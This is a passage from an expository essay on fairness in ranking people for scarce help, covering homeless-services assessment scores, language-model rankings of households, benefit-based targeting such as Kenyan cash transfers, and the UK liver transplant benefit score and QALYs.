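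The advisers also rewrote questions to make honest answers easier. The question about selling medicine now comes with a promise that a "yes" will not lead to punishment, and case managers should wait until they know a client before asking it. In a pilot with 49 clients, one case manager learned new things about two people they had already worked with for more than a year. The pilot did not keep clients' answers, so it can't show whether disclosure became more equal. The researchers also chose the points using answers to the old wording, so if people now disclose more, the measured accuracy and racial gaps may no longer hold. The USC Center for AI in Society recommends checking the data regularly.

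It also advised ranking people by the new score without making anyone below a cut-off ineligible, because groups can have different average scores even on an unbiased tool. But according to Johnston and colleagues, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) now uses the score to decide who is eligible and no longer to rank people. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice for sessions in April 2026, describes the 19-question tool as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults.

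A low threshold reduces the effect of a racial gap in scores, as the bell-curve example suggests, but the agency then needs another way to choose who gets a home among those who qualify. LAHSA's *Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System Shifting to Document Ready Housing Referrals* (2023) describes one such criterion, having paperwork ready, which the agency adopted to fill empty homes faster because people with their documents can move in sooner. KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing* reports that a policy of Mayor Bass also lets people already in shelters go to the front of the queue. Both changes may disadvantage people who sleep outside, who can easily lose documents and may have no caseworker to help them replace them.

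Officials have continued to argue about the threshold. In a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), members asked whether a recent reduction in the threshold had filled homes faster, and whether it was leaving some empty.

The racial gap in scores did not necessarily lead to a gap in housing. Johnston and colleagues report that a city committee found Black clients received permanent supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups, but returned to homelessness much more often. Caseworkers may have made up for some low scores, since research cited by Moon and colleagues found that workers sometimes reassessed a client when the score did not match their own view. Equal placement rates don't show that Black clients received as much housing as they needed.

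### Scores from administrative records

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has replaced clients' own disclosures with government records it already holds. Its Allegheny Housing Assessment scores people using their recorded contact with public services, so a stay in a psychiatric ward can count even if the client is too ashamed to mention it.

In the Los Angeles study, a model with about 100 predictors, including past use of county health, benefits and justice services, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the most accurate version built from the questionnaire. But part of this improvement is circular, because the adverse events also came mostly from county records. Someone who never uses county services leaves few traces in either the predictors or the outcomes, so a low score looks correct even if the person is very ill.

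Suppose two men have the same untreated psychosis. Police have taken one to a county hospital three times, while the other lives in his car and sees nobody. A score based on records will rank the first man far above the second for help. People who recently moved to the area, who avoid officials because of their immigration status, or who stay with friends instead of in shelters are also likely to have few records. Answering questions more openly won't help them unless the agency offers another way to be assessed.

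The effect on Black clients is harder to predict. More contact with police would raise their scores, while less medical treatment would lower them, as it lowered the predicted costs of Black patients in the hospital study. The net effect depends on which records a county uses and which outcome it predicts.

Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 workers in Toronto's homeless services and observed 21 for about 60 hours. Toronto uses its own assessment, which staff update as they get to know clients and clients share more. This gives people time to build trust, but a file with little information may mean only that the client is new. A model trained on such files could underestimate the needs of clients who have not known their caseworker long.

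### Language models as rankers of need

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could rank households from their assessment answers. They used assessments from St. Louis covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the data private, they ran two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households and chose which one in each pair should get the more intensive help. An algorithm then combined the choices into a ranking.

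The researchers ran each model twice and compared the results with the VI-SPDAT and with a medical frailty score that St. Louis also uses. In the table, 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. The ranges cover the three populations.

| Rank correlation | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Between two runs of the same model | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
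| With the VI-SPDAT | −0.20 to −0.07 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| With the frailty score | −0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

Disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is weak evidence that a ranking is bad, since the VI-SPDAT barely predicted harm in Los Angeles. Disagreement between two runs is more serious, because a family's place in the queue would depend on which run the agency used. Missing answers also affected the rankings of families and young people, so refusing to answer could change someone's place.

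The rankings did no better at predicting whom caseworkers had helped. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT predicted who received intensive services with an AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.51 to 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance. The VI-SPDAT has an advantage in this test because caseworkers were supposed to take it into account. Help also depended on which homes were free.

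In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models ten pairs of household profiles. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour the household with the lower risk. HUD's policy is to put the most vulnerable first, so an agency that asks a model whom to "prioritize" may get a recommendation that contradicts that policy.

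Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, returned to the St. Louis data with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added emergency-room patients. They also measured whether a model contradicted itself within a run, by placing household A above B, B above C, and C above A. If every pair of n households is compared and household i wins sᵢ times, the number of such loops is

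T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all groups of three households. The second counts the groups without a loop, each of which has exactly one household that beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of loops. For large n, ζ is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups that form loops. If choices are random, r is about 25% and ζ is near 0.

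For families, ζ was 0.87 for Llama, 0.82 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen, so about 3% to 5% of groups formed loops. Qwen's choices were the least consistent within a run but the most stable between runs, with about 3% of pairs changing order, compared with 6% for the other two models.

These results are far more stable than the earlier ones, even for Llama-3-8B, which both studies tested on the same families. The new prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason, and the researchers had revised it to improve consistency, so some of the earlier instability probably came from the set-up. But the new prompt defined vulnerability as the chance that a household would need homeless services again after receiving help. Scores based on this definition estimate Y(1), the outcome with help, and are neither need scores nor benefit scores.

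Neither study reports results by race or compares the rankings with later harm. The 2026 study notes that its checks can't detect perfectly consistent bias. A model that always ranked Black households too low could have a ζ of 1 and produce the same ranking in every run. The results also apply only to the models and prompts tested.

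## Ranking people by how much they would gain

Homeless services mostly try to house the people in greatest need. An agency could instead use a benefit score to give each place to whoever would gain most from it. If the scores are accurate, this produces the largest possible total gain. But it can still send most of the help to one group, because that group may contain more of the people who would gain a lot.

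### How an agency learns who gains

An analyst estimates gains by comparing people who got help with similar people who did not. A randomised trial makes the comparison fair, because chance decides who gets help. The simplest method is to fit one model to the people who got help and another to those who did not. For each person, the estimated gain is the first model's prediction minus the second's.

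Sharma and Wilder used a method that also corrects each prediction with what happened to the person. Let m₁ be the predicted outcome with help, m₀ the predicted outcome without it, and e the chance of getting help. For someone who got help and had outcome Y, the estimated gain is

m₁ + (Y − m₁) / e − m₀.

Suppose half the applicants to a training course got a place, and the models predict that two of the trainees would each earn $1,000 a month with the course and $900 without it. One actually earns $1,050, so the estimated gain is 1,000 + 50/0.5 − 900 = $200. The other earns $950, so the estimated gain is $0. These individual estimates are very noisy, but the errors cancel out over many people, so a final model averages the estimates over people with similar traits.

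An agency without a trial can apply the same formula to its records, but one group can lose out if the records are incomplete. Suppose surgeons operated on men at every stage of an illness but on women only as a last resort, and the records don't show this. The women who had surgery did badly, so the score underestimates how much women gain, and the hospital offers fewer of them surgery in future.

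Even with a trial, the choice of method can change who appears to gain. In the working paper on their Kenyan cash transfer study, Haushofer and colleagues used three methods to choose households from the same data, with the same mild preference for helping the poor. They then compared the predicted gain in household consumption with the gain the trial showed for the chosen households:

| Method | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
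|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | $816 | $354 |
| Lasso | $498 | $355 |
| Causal forest | $325 | $443 |

A causal forest divides people into groups whose gains differ, instead of predicting outcomes with and without help separately and subtracting. The subtraction may partly explain why the other two methods went wrong. If chance makes some households' predicted consumption without help too low, those households look both poorer and more responsive to help than they are. An agency could then wrongly conclude that the poorest people gain the most.

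### Three men treated for every woman

Suppose the estimates are perfect. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, imagine a team of doctors choosing which cancer patients should have surgery. Half of the patients are men, and there is room to operate on half of all patients. A biopsy gives each patient a severity w between 0 and 1. The chance of surviving for two years is

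without surgery: 0.5 − w/5  
with surgery: 0.5 + 2w/15

Surgery therefore adds w/3 to the chance of survival for both men and women. At a severity of 0.6, for example, it raises the chance from 38% to 58%.

The men tend to have more severe cancer. The share of patients with a severity above w is 1 − w² among men and (1 − w)² among women. To save the most lives, the team operates on everyone with a severity above one half, which is 75% of men and 25% of women.

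Every number is exact, so neither label bias nor prediction error contributes to this gap. Ranking by need would produce the same gap, because the patients who gain most from surgery are also the least likely to survive without it.

Plecko and Bareinboim define a policy as benefit-fair if people with the same expected gain have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group:

P(treated | gain = δ, man) = P(treated | gain = δ, woman), for every δ.

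The surgeons' policy satisfies benefit fairness because a patient whose expected gain is δ has a severity of 3δ, whether male or female, and gets surgery if 3δ is above one half. More generally, Plecko and Bareinboim prove that an agency can both maximise the total gain and satisfy benefit fairness by treating people in order of expected gain, highest first, until the places run out. If people are tied at the cut-off, the agency holds a lottery among them with equal odds.

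Benefit fairness has been described as a minimal requirement. A hospital would violate it by operating on men whose estimated benefit is above 0.4 but only on women whose estimated benefit is above 0.6. Any policy with a single cut-off satisfies it, however unequal the results, as long as the hospital's estimates are correct.

Among patients whose lives surgery would save, the policy treats seven-eighths of the men and half of the women, which seems much harder to defend. A standard called principal fairness forbids such a gap, but no hospital can check for it, because nobody knows which patients surgery would save. At a severity of 0.6, surgery might save 20% of patients and harm none, or it might save 58% and kill 38% who would otherwise have lived. Even a perfect trial would show the same survival rates in both cases.

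In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) propose a different standard, equal benefit, which requires the gains from a new policy to follow the same distribution in every group. Since nobody observes individual gains, they have to assume how a person's outcomes under the old and new policies are related, and even then can only bound the distribution. A simpler version requires only the average gain to be the same in every group. In the surgery example, that would mean treating a third of men and two-thirds of women.

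The following table compares four policies in a hospital with 500 men and 500 women:

| Policy | Men treated | Women treated | Men saved | Women saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 75% | 25% | 97 | 28 | 125 |
| Gap of at most 20 points | 60% | 40% | 83 | 39 | 122 |
| Equal shares treated | 50% | 50% | 72 | 44 | 116 |
| Equal average gain | 33% | 67% | 51 | 51 | 101 |

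Here "saved" means the expected increase in survivors. Narrowing the gap to 20 points reduces the number saved by about three, while equalising the average gain reduces it by 24. More accurate predictions would not settle the disagreement between someone who chooses the first row because they want equal treatment for equal gains and someone who chooses the last because they want equal average gains.

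Gultchin and colleagues also propose a constraint that targets only differences in how groups respond to the same treatment. In this example, men and women of equal severity respond identically, so that constraint would not change the first policy.

### Deciding which causes of the gap are unfair

Plecko and Bareinboim suggest finding out why the groups gain differently before deciding whether to intervene. They divide the gap in average gain into three parts:

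gap in average gain = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

- The direct effect is the difference that remains between men and women who are alike in every other recorded way. An operation that surgeons developed on men might work less well on women of the same severity.
- The indirect effect works through something that sex influences, such as the severity of the illness at diagnosis.
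- The spurious effect comes from a characteristic that goes along with sex but isn't caused by it. If male patients happen to be older, for example, part of the gap may come from age.

In the surgery example, the average gain is 2/9 for men and 1/9 for women. Severity explains the whole difference, so the direct and spurious effects are zero.

If the hospital judges one of these paths discriminatory, it can apply a stricter standard called causal benefit fairness. It first recalculates each person's gain as if group membership had no influence along that path. It then gives people with the same adjusted gain the same chance of treatment.

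Suppose the team learns that women have less severe cancer because regular screening catches it earlier, and decides to remove this effect. For a woman with severity w, the team replaces her severity with that of the man who ranks the same among men as she does among women, which is √(1 − (1 − w)²). A woman with a severity of 0.5 is sicker than 75% of the women. The man at the same rank has a severity of 0.87, so her adjusted gain is 29 percentage points instead of 17.

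To fill all the places, the team would now operate on men above a severity of 0.71 and women above 0.29. This policy treats equal shares of both groups and saves 116 people instead of 125. The adjusted gains are what women would get from surgery if their cancer had been found as late as men's. The policy would be the best one in that case, but women's cancer is actually found earlier.

The choice of path is also questionable. A man with a severity of 0.7 would gain 23 points from surgery and doesn't get it, while a woman with a severity of 0.3 would gain 10 points and does. Early diagnosis is an advantage for women, so it is odd to compensate them for it. Screening men would deal with the cause. The calculation can remove any path the hospital names, but it can't show that the path was unjust.

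The method also needs strong assumptions:

- The hospital has the right causal diagram, including which traits sex influences and which merely go along with it.
- Its data include everything that influenced both past treatment and survival, unless they come from a trial.
- It can work out what a woman's severity would have been under different circumstances. In the example, this means assuming that women would keep their order of severity if none of them had been screened.

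Plecko and Bareinboim tried the method on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Of 50,827 patients, 5,404 went on a ventilator during the first two days. Men were about 2.2 percentage points more likely to get one, and 1.6 points of that gap were a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely than men to get a ventilator at every level of estimated benefit.

They then simulated giving the same number of ventilators to the patients with the highest estimated benefit. The gap fell to 0.9 points, and to 0.7 when they removed the direct effect of sex on benefit. In this case, ranking by benefit would have reduced an existing disparity.

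The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because the measure of benefit was blood oxygen over the next three hours, not survival. The model also used only age, sex and three measures of the patient's condition, while doctors see much more at the bedside. If they ventilated patients for reasons missing from the records, the estimated benefits could be wrong, and by different amounts for men and women.

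### Sen's objection to maximising gains

In the market-stall example, Amina's illness makes her poor and also stops her from turning a grant into income. Amartya Sen used a similar case to object to utilitarianism in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much wellbeing as someone else from any given income. A utilitarian dividing money between them would give the disabled person less, so that person would have a lower income and also get less wellbeing from it.

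Suppose there is $500 to divide. An income y gives the other person a wellbeing of √y and the disabled person half of that:

| Aim | Money for disabled person | Money for other person | Disabled person's wellbeing | Other person's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | $100 | $400 | 5 | 20 |
| Equal money | $250 | $250 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Equal wellbeing | $400 | $100 | 10 | 10 |

The utilitarian allocation gives the disabled person a fifth of the money. The measurements are correct, so this is a case of measure bias. Sen concluded that fairness should concern what people are able to do and be, such as moving around freely, rather than the wellbeing they get from their money.

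A utilitarian can reply that disability often makes an extra dollar more valuable. Suppose a disabled person needs 28% more income than others to reach the same standard of living, as the American estimate suggests. An income of y then gives that person the wellbeing that others get from y/1.28. Under the formula y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), an extra dollar is worth

1.28^(ρ−1)

times as much to the disabled person as to someone else with the same income. At ρ = 3 it is worth 1.64 times as much, so a utilitarian gives the disabled person more money. At ρ = 1 the two dollars are worth the same, and below that the disabled person gets less.

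This reply works for a utilitarian who measures wellbeing and thinks that extra income adds much less to it as income rises. It doesn't help much in practice if an agency's benefit score predicts gains in dollars. Scoring gains that way amounts to setting ρ = 0, where the same dollar buys the disabled person only 78% as much.

Utilitarians can also question the kind of help on offer. Treating Amina's illness might do more good than giving a grant to anyone on the list, since treatment would let her use the money she already earns. But an agency that only hands out grants can't offer treatment, and its ranking doesn't show that another kind of help would be better.

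A third response is to accept the result. In the table, moving from the largest total to equal wellbeing raises the disabled person's wellbeing from 5 to 10 but lowers the other person's from 20 to 10. A defender of equality has to explain why the disabled person's gain is worth the other person's loss.

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. In Sen's case they disagree with utilitarians and also with one another, because the split depends on how much priority they give the worse off. A mild prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the two people's wellbeing would still give the disabled person less, $193 of the $500. One who adds up logarithms would give each person $250, and only a stronger priority gives the disabled person more than half.

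An agency can also help worse-off people without setting explicit equity weights or targets for particular groups. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that a risk-averse planner, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, shifts treatment towards people with lower welfare, compared with a planner who looks only at the average. Having no explicit weights or targets may make the policy easier to defend, but someone still has to choose how much risk aversion is right.

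### Cash transfers in Kenya

Sen's objection matters less in practice if the neediest people also gain the most. The Kenyan study by Haushofer and colleagues is one of the most direct tests of this.

GiveDirectly, a charity that one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. This was three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year. The researchers surveyed 4,749 eligible households, in villages with and without transfers, 9 to 31 months after payments were due to start. Using 16 traits, such as household size and livestock, they predicted each household's outcomes without the money and how much it would gain from receiving the money. They compared the half predicted to be poorest without the money with the half predicted to gain the most.

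Without transfers, people in the poorest half consumed $503 each, compared with $911 in the half with the largest predicted gains. Transfers raised household consumption by $247 in the poorest half and by $405 in the half predicted to gain the most. The two halves overlap because some poor households also gain a lot.

The difference in consumption gains is uncertain, because the researchers' preferred 95% interval runs from $268 in favour of the high-gain half to $31 in favour of the poorest half. The gaps for assets and income were smaller, and their intervals also included zero. The data therefore give some evidence of a conflict between need and benefit for consumption, but little for assets or income.

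The researchers used attitudes to risk to express how much a planner would have to care about equality to prefer the poorest half. A planner who cares only about the total would value a coin toss between $0 and $100 at $50. A planner would have to value it at about $36 to $38 to choose the poorest half over the half who would gain most. People's choices in a Nairobi laboratory implied a value of about $49, but a person's caution about small bets is a weak guide to how much a government should care about the poor.

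### Which Kenyan households would lose

Household size was the most important predictor of both consumption and gains. Larger households consumed more per person and gained more from the transfer, perhaps because they had someone to spare for a new business. Households with older heads were more often in the poorest half, while middle-aged heads were more common in the high-gain half. Ranking by gain instead of poverty would therefore tend to move money from small and elderly households to larger ones with more working-age adults.

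Every household received the same sum, and the researchers counted the gain to the whole household. On an index of food security, which included questions about skipping meals, the poorest half gained as much as the high-gain half. The researchers think this index behaves like a per-person measure, which makes gains look smaller in large households. On total household food consumption, the high-gain half gained about twice as much as the poorest half. As with equivalence scales, the choice of how to account for household size can reverse the ranking.

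Haushofer and colleagues also warn that widow-headed households seemed to gain less, and that maximising gains could deepen existing inequalities. Their evidence about widows is mixed. With other traits held at their averages, the model predicted slightly larger gains in consumption and income for widows and smaller gains in assets, but widowhood had little influence on the predictions. If widows do gain less, it may be because they live with fewer working-age adults.

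The study did not report how many widows each policy would choose. It can't show what would happen to ethnic or religious minorities, because the area was fairly uniform in both respects. It also did not measure who within a household benefited, so a transfer could count as a success even if a woman in a large household gained nothing from it.

The researchers suggest that an aid agency could give cash to those who gain most from it while removing the barriers that stop others from benefiting. Larger or longer-lasting transfers might also help groups that gain little from a single payment. The researchers don't conclude that agencies should give up on the poorest.

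### Five other trials

In most of the five trials that Sharma and Wilder compared, however, people who were worse off gained more on average. The kind of help may explain some of the difference. One trial tested a liquorice gargle for sore throats after surgery, and a patient who would have had no pain can't gain from it. But a very poor household can gain little from capital if it has no spare worker.

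Liu and colleagues found that, among people claiming unemployment insurance, the estimated gain from services did not follow a straight line as predicted risk rose. They conclude that ranking on risk alone was not the best policy. Their argument depends on the gain falling at some point as risk rises, because if it kept rising, even more slowly, ranking by risk and ranking by gain would put people in the same order.

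Sharma and Wilder then asked how strongly a policymaker would have to favour needier people for ranking by need to do better than ranking by benefit. They measured this preference as the ratio of the weight given to a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of need to the weight given to the same gain for someone at the 25th. They tried ratios of up to 100.

They ran the comparison in two ways. In the realistic version, the benefit score used only traits that an agency could record. In the other version, the score also had access to people's actual outcomes, to imitate a far better model. To imitate biased records, they removed some of the treated people who seemed to gain most and some of the untreated people who seemed to have least to gain. With 10% removed, ranking by need won at these ratios:

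| Trial | Using recorded traits | With access to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for very poor families, India | 1 | 70 |
| Job training, United States | none up to 100 | 26 |
| Gargle for sore throats | 1 | 55 |
| Acupuncture for headaches | 4.5 | 43 |
| Small classes, Tennessee | 4.5 | none up to 100 |

A ratio of 1 means that ranking by need did at least as well as ranking by expected gain, even when everyone's gains counted equally. When the model used only recorded traits, the ratio was 1 in two of the five trials. In such cases, an agency has no reason to switch to a benefit score, regardless of how much it values equality.

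The second column is less informative than it looks because, with no data removed, that version ranked people by the same noisy estimates that the researchers then used to count the gains. Under equal weights, it would have come out ahead even if all the apparent differences in gain were due to chance. The large ratios are better read as a limit on what more data could achieve than as a forecast.

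The first column is also uncertain because the trials were small, with 236 patients in the gargle trial and 401 in the acupuncture trial. In the job-training trial, no ratio was high enough when 20% of the data was removed, but a ratio of 1 was enough when 25% was removed. Only the class-size trial, with 3,712 pupils, showed a statistically clear advantage for ranking by benefit using recorded traits.

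Sharma and Wilder don't report results by sex or race, so their comparison can't show whether either ranking favours a group. A benefit score could raise the total in all five trials and still give most places to men, or to women. The job-training data include each person's race and age, so researchers could count the people each ranking would choose by race and age.

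## Predicted benefit in medicine: liver transplants and quality-adjusted life years

Since 2018, Britain has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of its donated livers. When a liver becomes available, the score estimates how much longer each adult on the national waiting list would live with it than without a transplant, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims for this scheme: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

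The NHS ranks patients by predicted benefit, rather than only by need or only by how long they would live after a transplant. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes benefit as a mix of the two, because it favours people who are likely to die without a transplant and to live for a good while with one.

The score applies to only some transplants. Children and the most urgent patients have separate lists, and doctors at individual centres choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About 2,400 of the livers went through the part of the scheme that uses the score.

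### The five-year limit

The score combines 21 facts about the patient, such as age and diagnosis, with seven about the donor, according to slides from NHS Blood and Transplant. As Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, one model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. If S₁(t) is the predicted chance of being alive after t years with the liver, and S₀(t) the chance without it, then

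score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

Each integral is the time a patient can expect to be alive during the next five years. Survival beyond that is not counted. The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period.

Suppose Ruth is 62 and Tom is 30, and the hospital knows exactly how long each would live:

| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
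|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 year | 15 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| Tom | 3 years | 40 years | 37 years | 2 years |

Ruth gets the liver, although Tom would gain 23 more years from it. Both would survive the five years with a transplant, so their benefit scores depend only on how soon each would die without one, which means the score is measuring need.

A slightly longer limit wouldn't help Tom. With a ten-year limit, Ruth gains nine years and Tom seven. He overtakes her only when the limit passes 17 years. In reality, some patients die soon after a transplant and others much later, so a longer limit would start to matter before 17 years.

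But it isn't obvious that Tom should go first, because he can wait longer for another liver. If one arrives in two years and he still lives to 70, giving Ruth the first liver yields 55 years of life between them, compared with 41 if Tom gets it and Ruth dies. But if sicker patients keep joining the list ahead of Tom and he dies waiting, giving Ruth the first liver yields only 18. The score is the same in both situations because it compares a transplant now with no transplant ever. Zou, Lederer and Rabinowitz (2018), in *Efficiency in Lung Transplant Allocation Strategies*, designed a rule for lungs that accounts for the chance of a later transplant. In simulations, it increased patients' average total life by 7.7% over the American lung score of the time.

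That lung score, which the United States introduced in 2005 and has since replaced, had a limit of one year:

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1095

Here P is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the first year after a transplant, and W is the number in the next year without one. P − 2W equals (P − W) − W, so the formula takes the one-year benefit, P − W, and subtracts W again to give extra priority for need. A patient with P = 250 and W = 100 scores 71, while one with P = 350 and W = 180 scores 66, even though the second patient would gain 20 more days.

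### Younger patients

In 2015, three years before the liver scheme began, a patient group warned officials that the five-year limit would underestimate how much younger people gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote this objection in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

In 2024, researchers used records from Edinburgh's transplant unit to model the scores of patients who were ill enough for the waiting list. Of the 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and qualified. On three standard measures of severity, the older and younger patients were equally ill. Their predicted benefits were very different:

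| Median prediction, in days out of five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, as it did for Ruth and Tom.

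Part of that difference may be real, since older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same test results. But past treatment distorts these records too, because the sickest patients tend to get transplants and leave the list. According to the Edinburgh study, biases in waiting-list data might limit the accuracy of the predictions.

The *Financial Times* investigated the score in 2023. According to Narayanan and colleagues, its report centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that an algorithm would decide her place in the queue. Her doctors knew little about the algorithm and couldn't override it, and she couldn't appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

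The Edinburgh results are slightly less extreme. Many younger patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer only if their disease was in the most urgent range, whereas older patients could reach one without being ill enough to join the list. According to a BBC report quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024), younger people waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, though that figure doesn't account for how ill people were.

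NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. The scheme can also be defended as fair, because death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages as livers moved from younger to older patients. That could count as an improvement for someone who wants everyone to have the same chance of surviving the wait, but not for someone who cares about years of life lost or years spent too ill to work or start a family.

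Trivedi said patients found the age gap particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through habits such as drinking. The score does not account for how a patient became ill. To include this, a committee would have to decide how many days of survival to deduct for a drinking habit, and Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to do this.

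### Patients with liver cancer

The five-year limit would disadvantage some younger patients even if every prediction were right. For cancer patients, the problem was the prediction itself. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, *The Lancet*, 2023) drew attention to it. Narayanan and colleagues explain that adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, made the model predict longer survival without a transplant, so the patient appeared to benefit less from one. During the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause for Covid, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

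The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the original cancer model used 660 registrations and the other used 3,859. The two groups may also have differed in ways the models didn't record. If the cancer patients were healthier in other respects, for example, their model would predict longer survival for any patient entered into it. Each model could look sensible on its own, so only someone who ran the same patient through both would see the mistake.

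The finding doesn't prove that every cancer patient should have ranked higher. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, clinicians replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify making some of them wait, but it doesn't explain why having cancer would lengthen anyone's life. Among American candidates between 2010 and 2019, expected survival without a transplant was shorter for those with liver cancer than for other candidates.

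NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022, when it had nearly twice as many cancer registrations to draw on. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities asked whether the update had worked.

### Deaths on the waiting list and the review

In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the share has since varied between 6% and 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

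These figures can't show how much of any improvement came from the score, because livers also began to be shared nationally instead of within regions. National sharing alone would help very sick people in places with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues accept the finding from follow-up studies that the scheme saves more lives than the old system, but suspect the reason is national sharing or a better assessment of need. If they are right, a simpler need score might save about as many people.

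The scheme's official review moved in that direction. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft review, describes recommendations for a need-based score that would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could calculate their own scores and appeal. Ruth would die sooner than Tom without a transplant, so a need score would help Tom only if it treated age differently.

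By December 2025 the committee had finished, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead work to put the review into practice. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

### Adding quality of life

The charities wanted quality of life in the score because some patients suffer badly without being close to death, and a score that counts only survival would give them almost no priority. One patient in their statement, who was 46 at transplant, had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Patients in this position join a separate list that ranks them by waiting time and receives about a tenth of the livers offered to non-urgent adults.

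The usual way to combine survival and quality of life is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Each year of life gets a value from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), though some scales allow negative values for states people consider worse than death. Ten years at a value of 0.6 count as six QALYs.

Suppose three people need a liver, and each would survive the next five years with a transplant. The first would also survive without one, but itching would keep that person's health value at 0.4, and a transplant would raise it to 0.9. Without a transplant, the other two would die after a year. One of them has a spinal injury and a health value of 0.6 throughout, and the other has no disability and a value of 0.9.

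| Patient | Extra years | Extra QALYs | Added years counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe itch | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spinal injury | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| No disability | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |

Counting quality of life makes the score reflect the first patient's suffering. But the patient with the spinal injury falls from joint first to last, because the transplant saves that person's life without repairing the spine. This would happen even if everyone's survival and health were known exactly, so it is measure bias. As in Sen's case, the disabled person gets less of what the score counts from the same help.

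Health agencies mostly use QALYs to compare treatments rather than to rank individual patients, but this can disadvantage a group in the same way. England's NICE, which advises the NHS on what to fund, uses them to judge whether a drug is worth its price. If an agency pays up to £30,000 per QALY, it would pay up to £300,000 for a drug that gives someone ten more years in full health. It would pay only up to £180,000 for a drug that gives ten more years to someone with a permanent disability valued at 0.6, so it may reject that drug as too expensive.

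### The double jeopardy objection

The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that this is a form of double jeopardy. A person who already has the misfortune of a disability also gets lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. He held that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to be saved, whatever others think of their quality of life.

Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Suppose a hospital can save only one of two people, who would then live for ten years. Each year counts as 1 QALY for one of them and 0.6 for the other, who has a disability, and you are equally likely to be either. If the hospital saves the non-disabled person, you have a half chance of ten QALYs, which averages to five. If it tosses a coin, you still have a half chance of surviving, but you are as likely to survive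 with the disability as without it, so the average falls to four. Being cautious doesn't change the comparison, because the chance of dying is the same under both rules.

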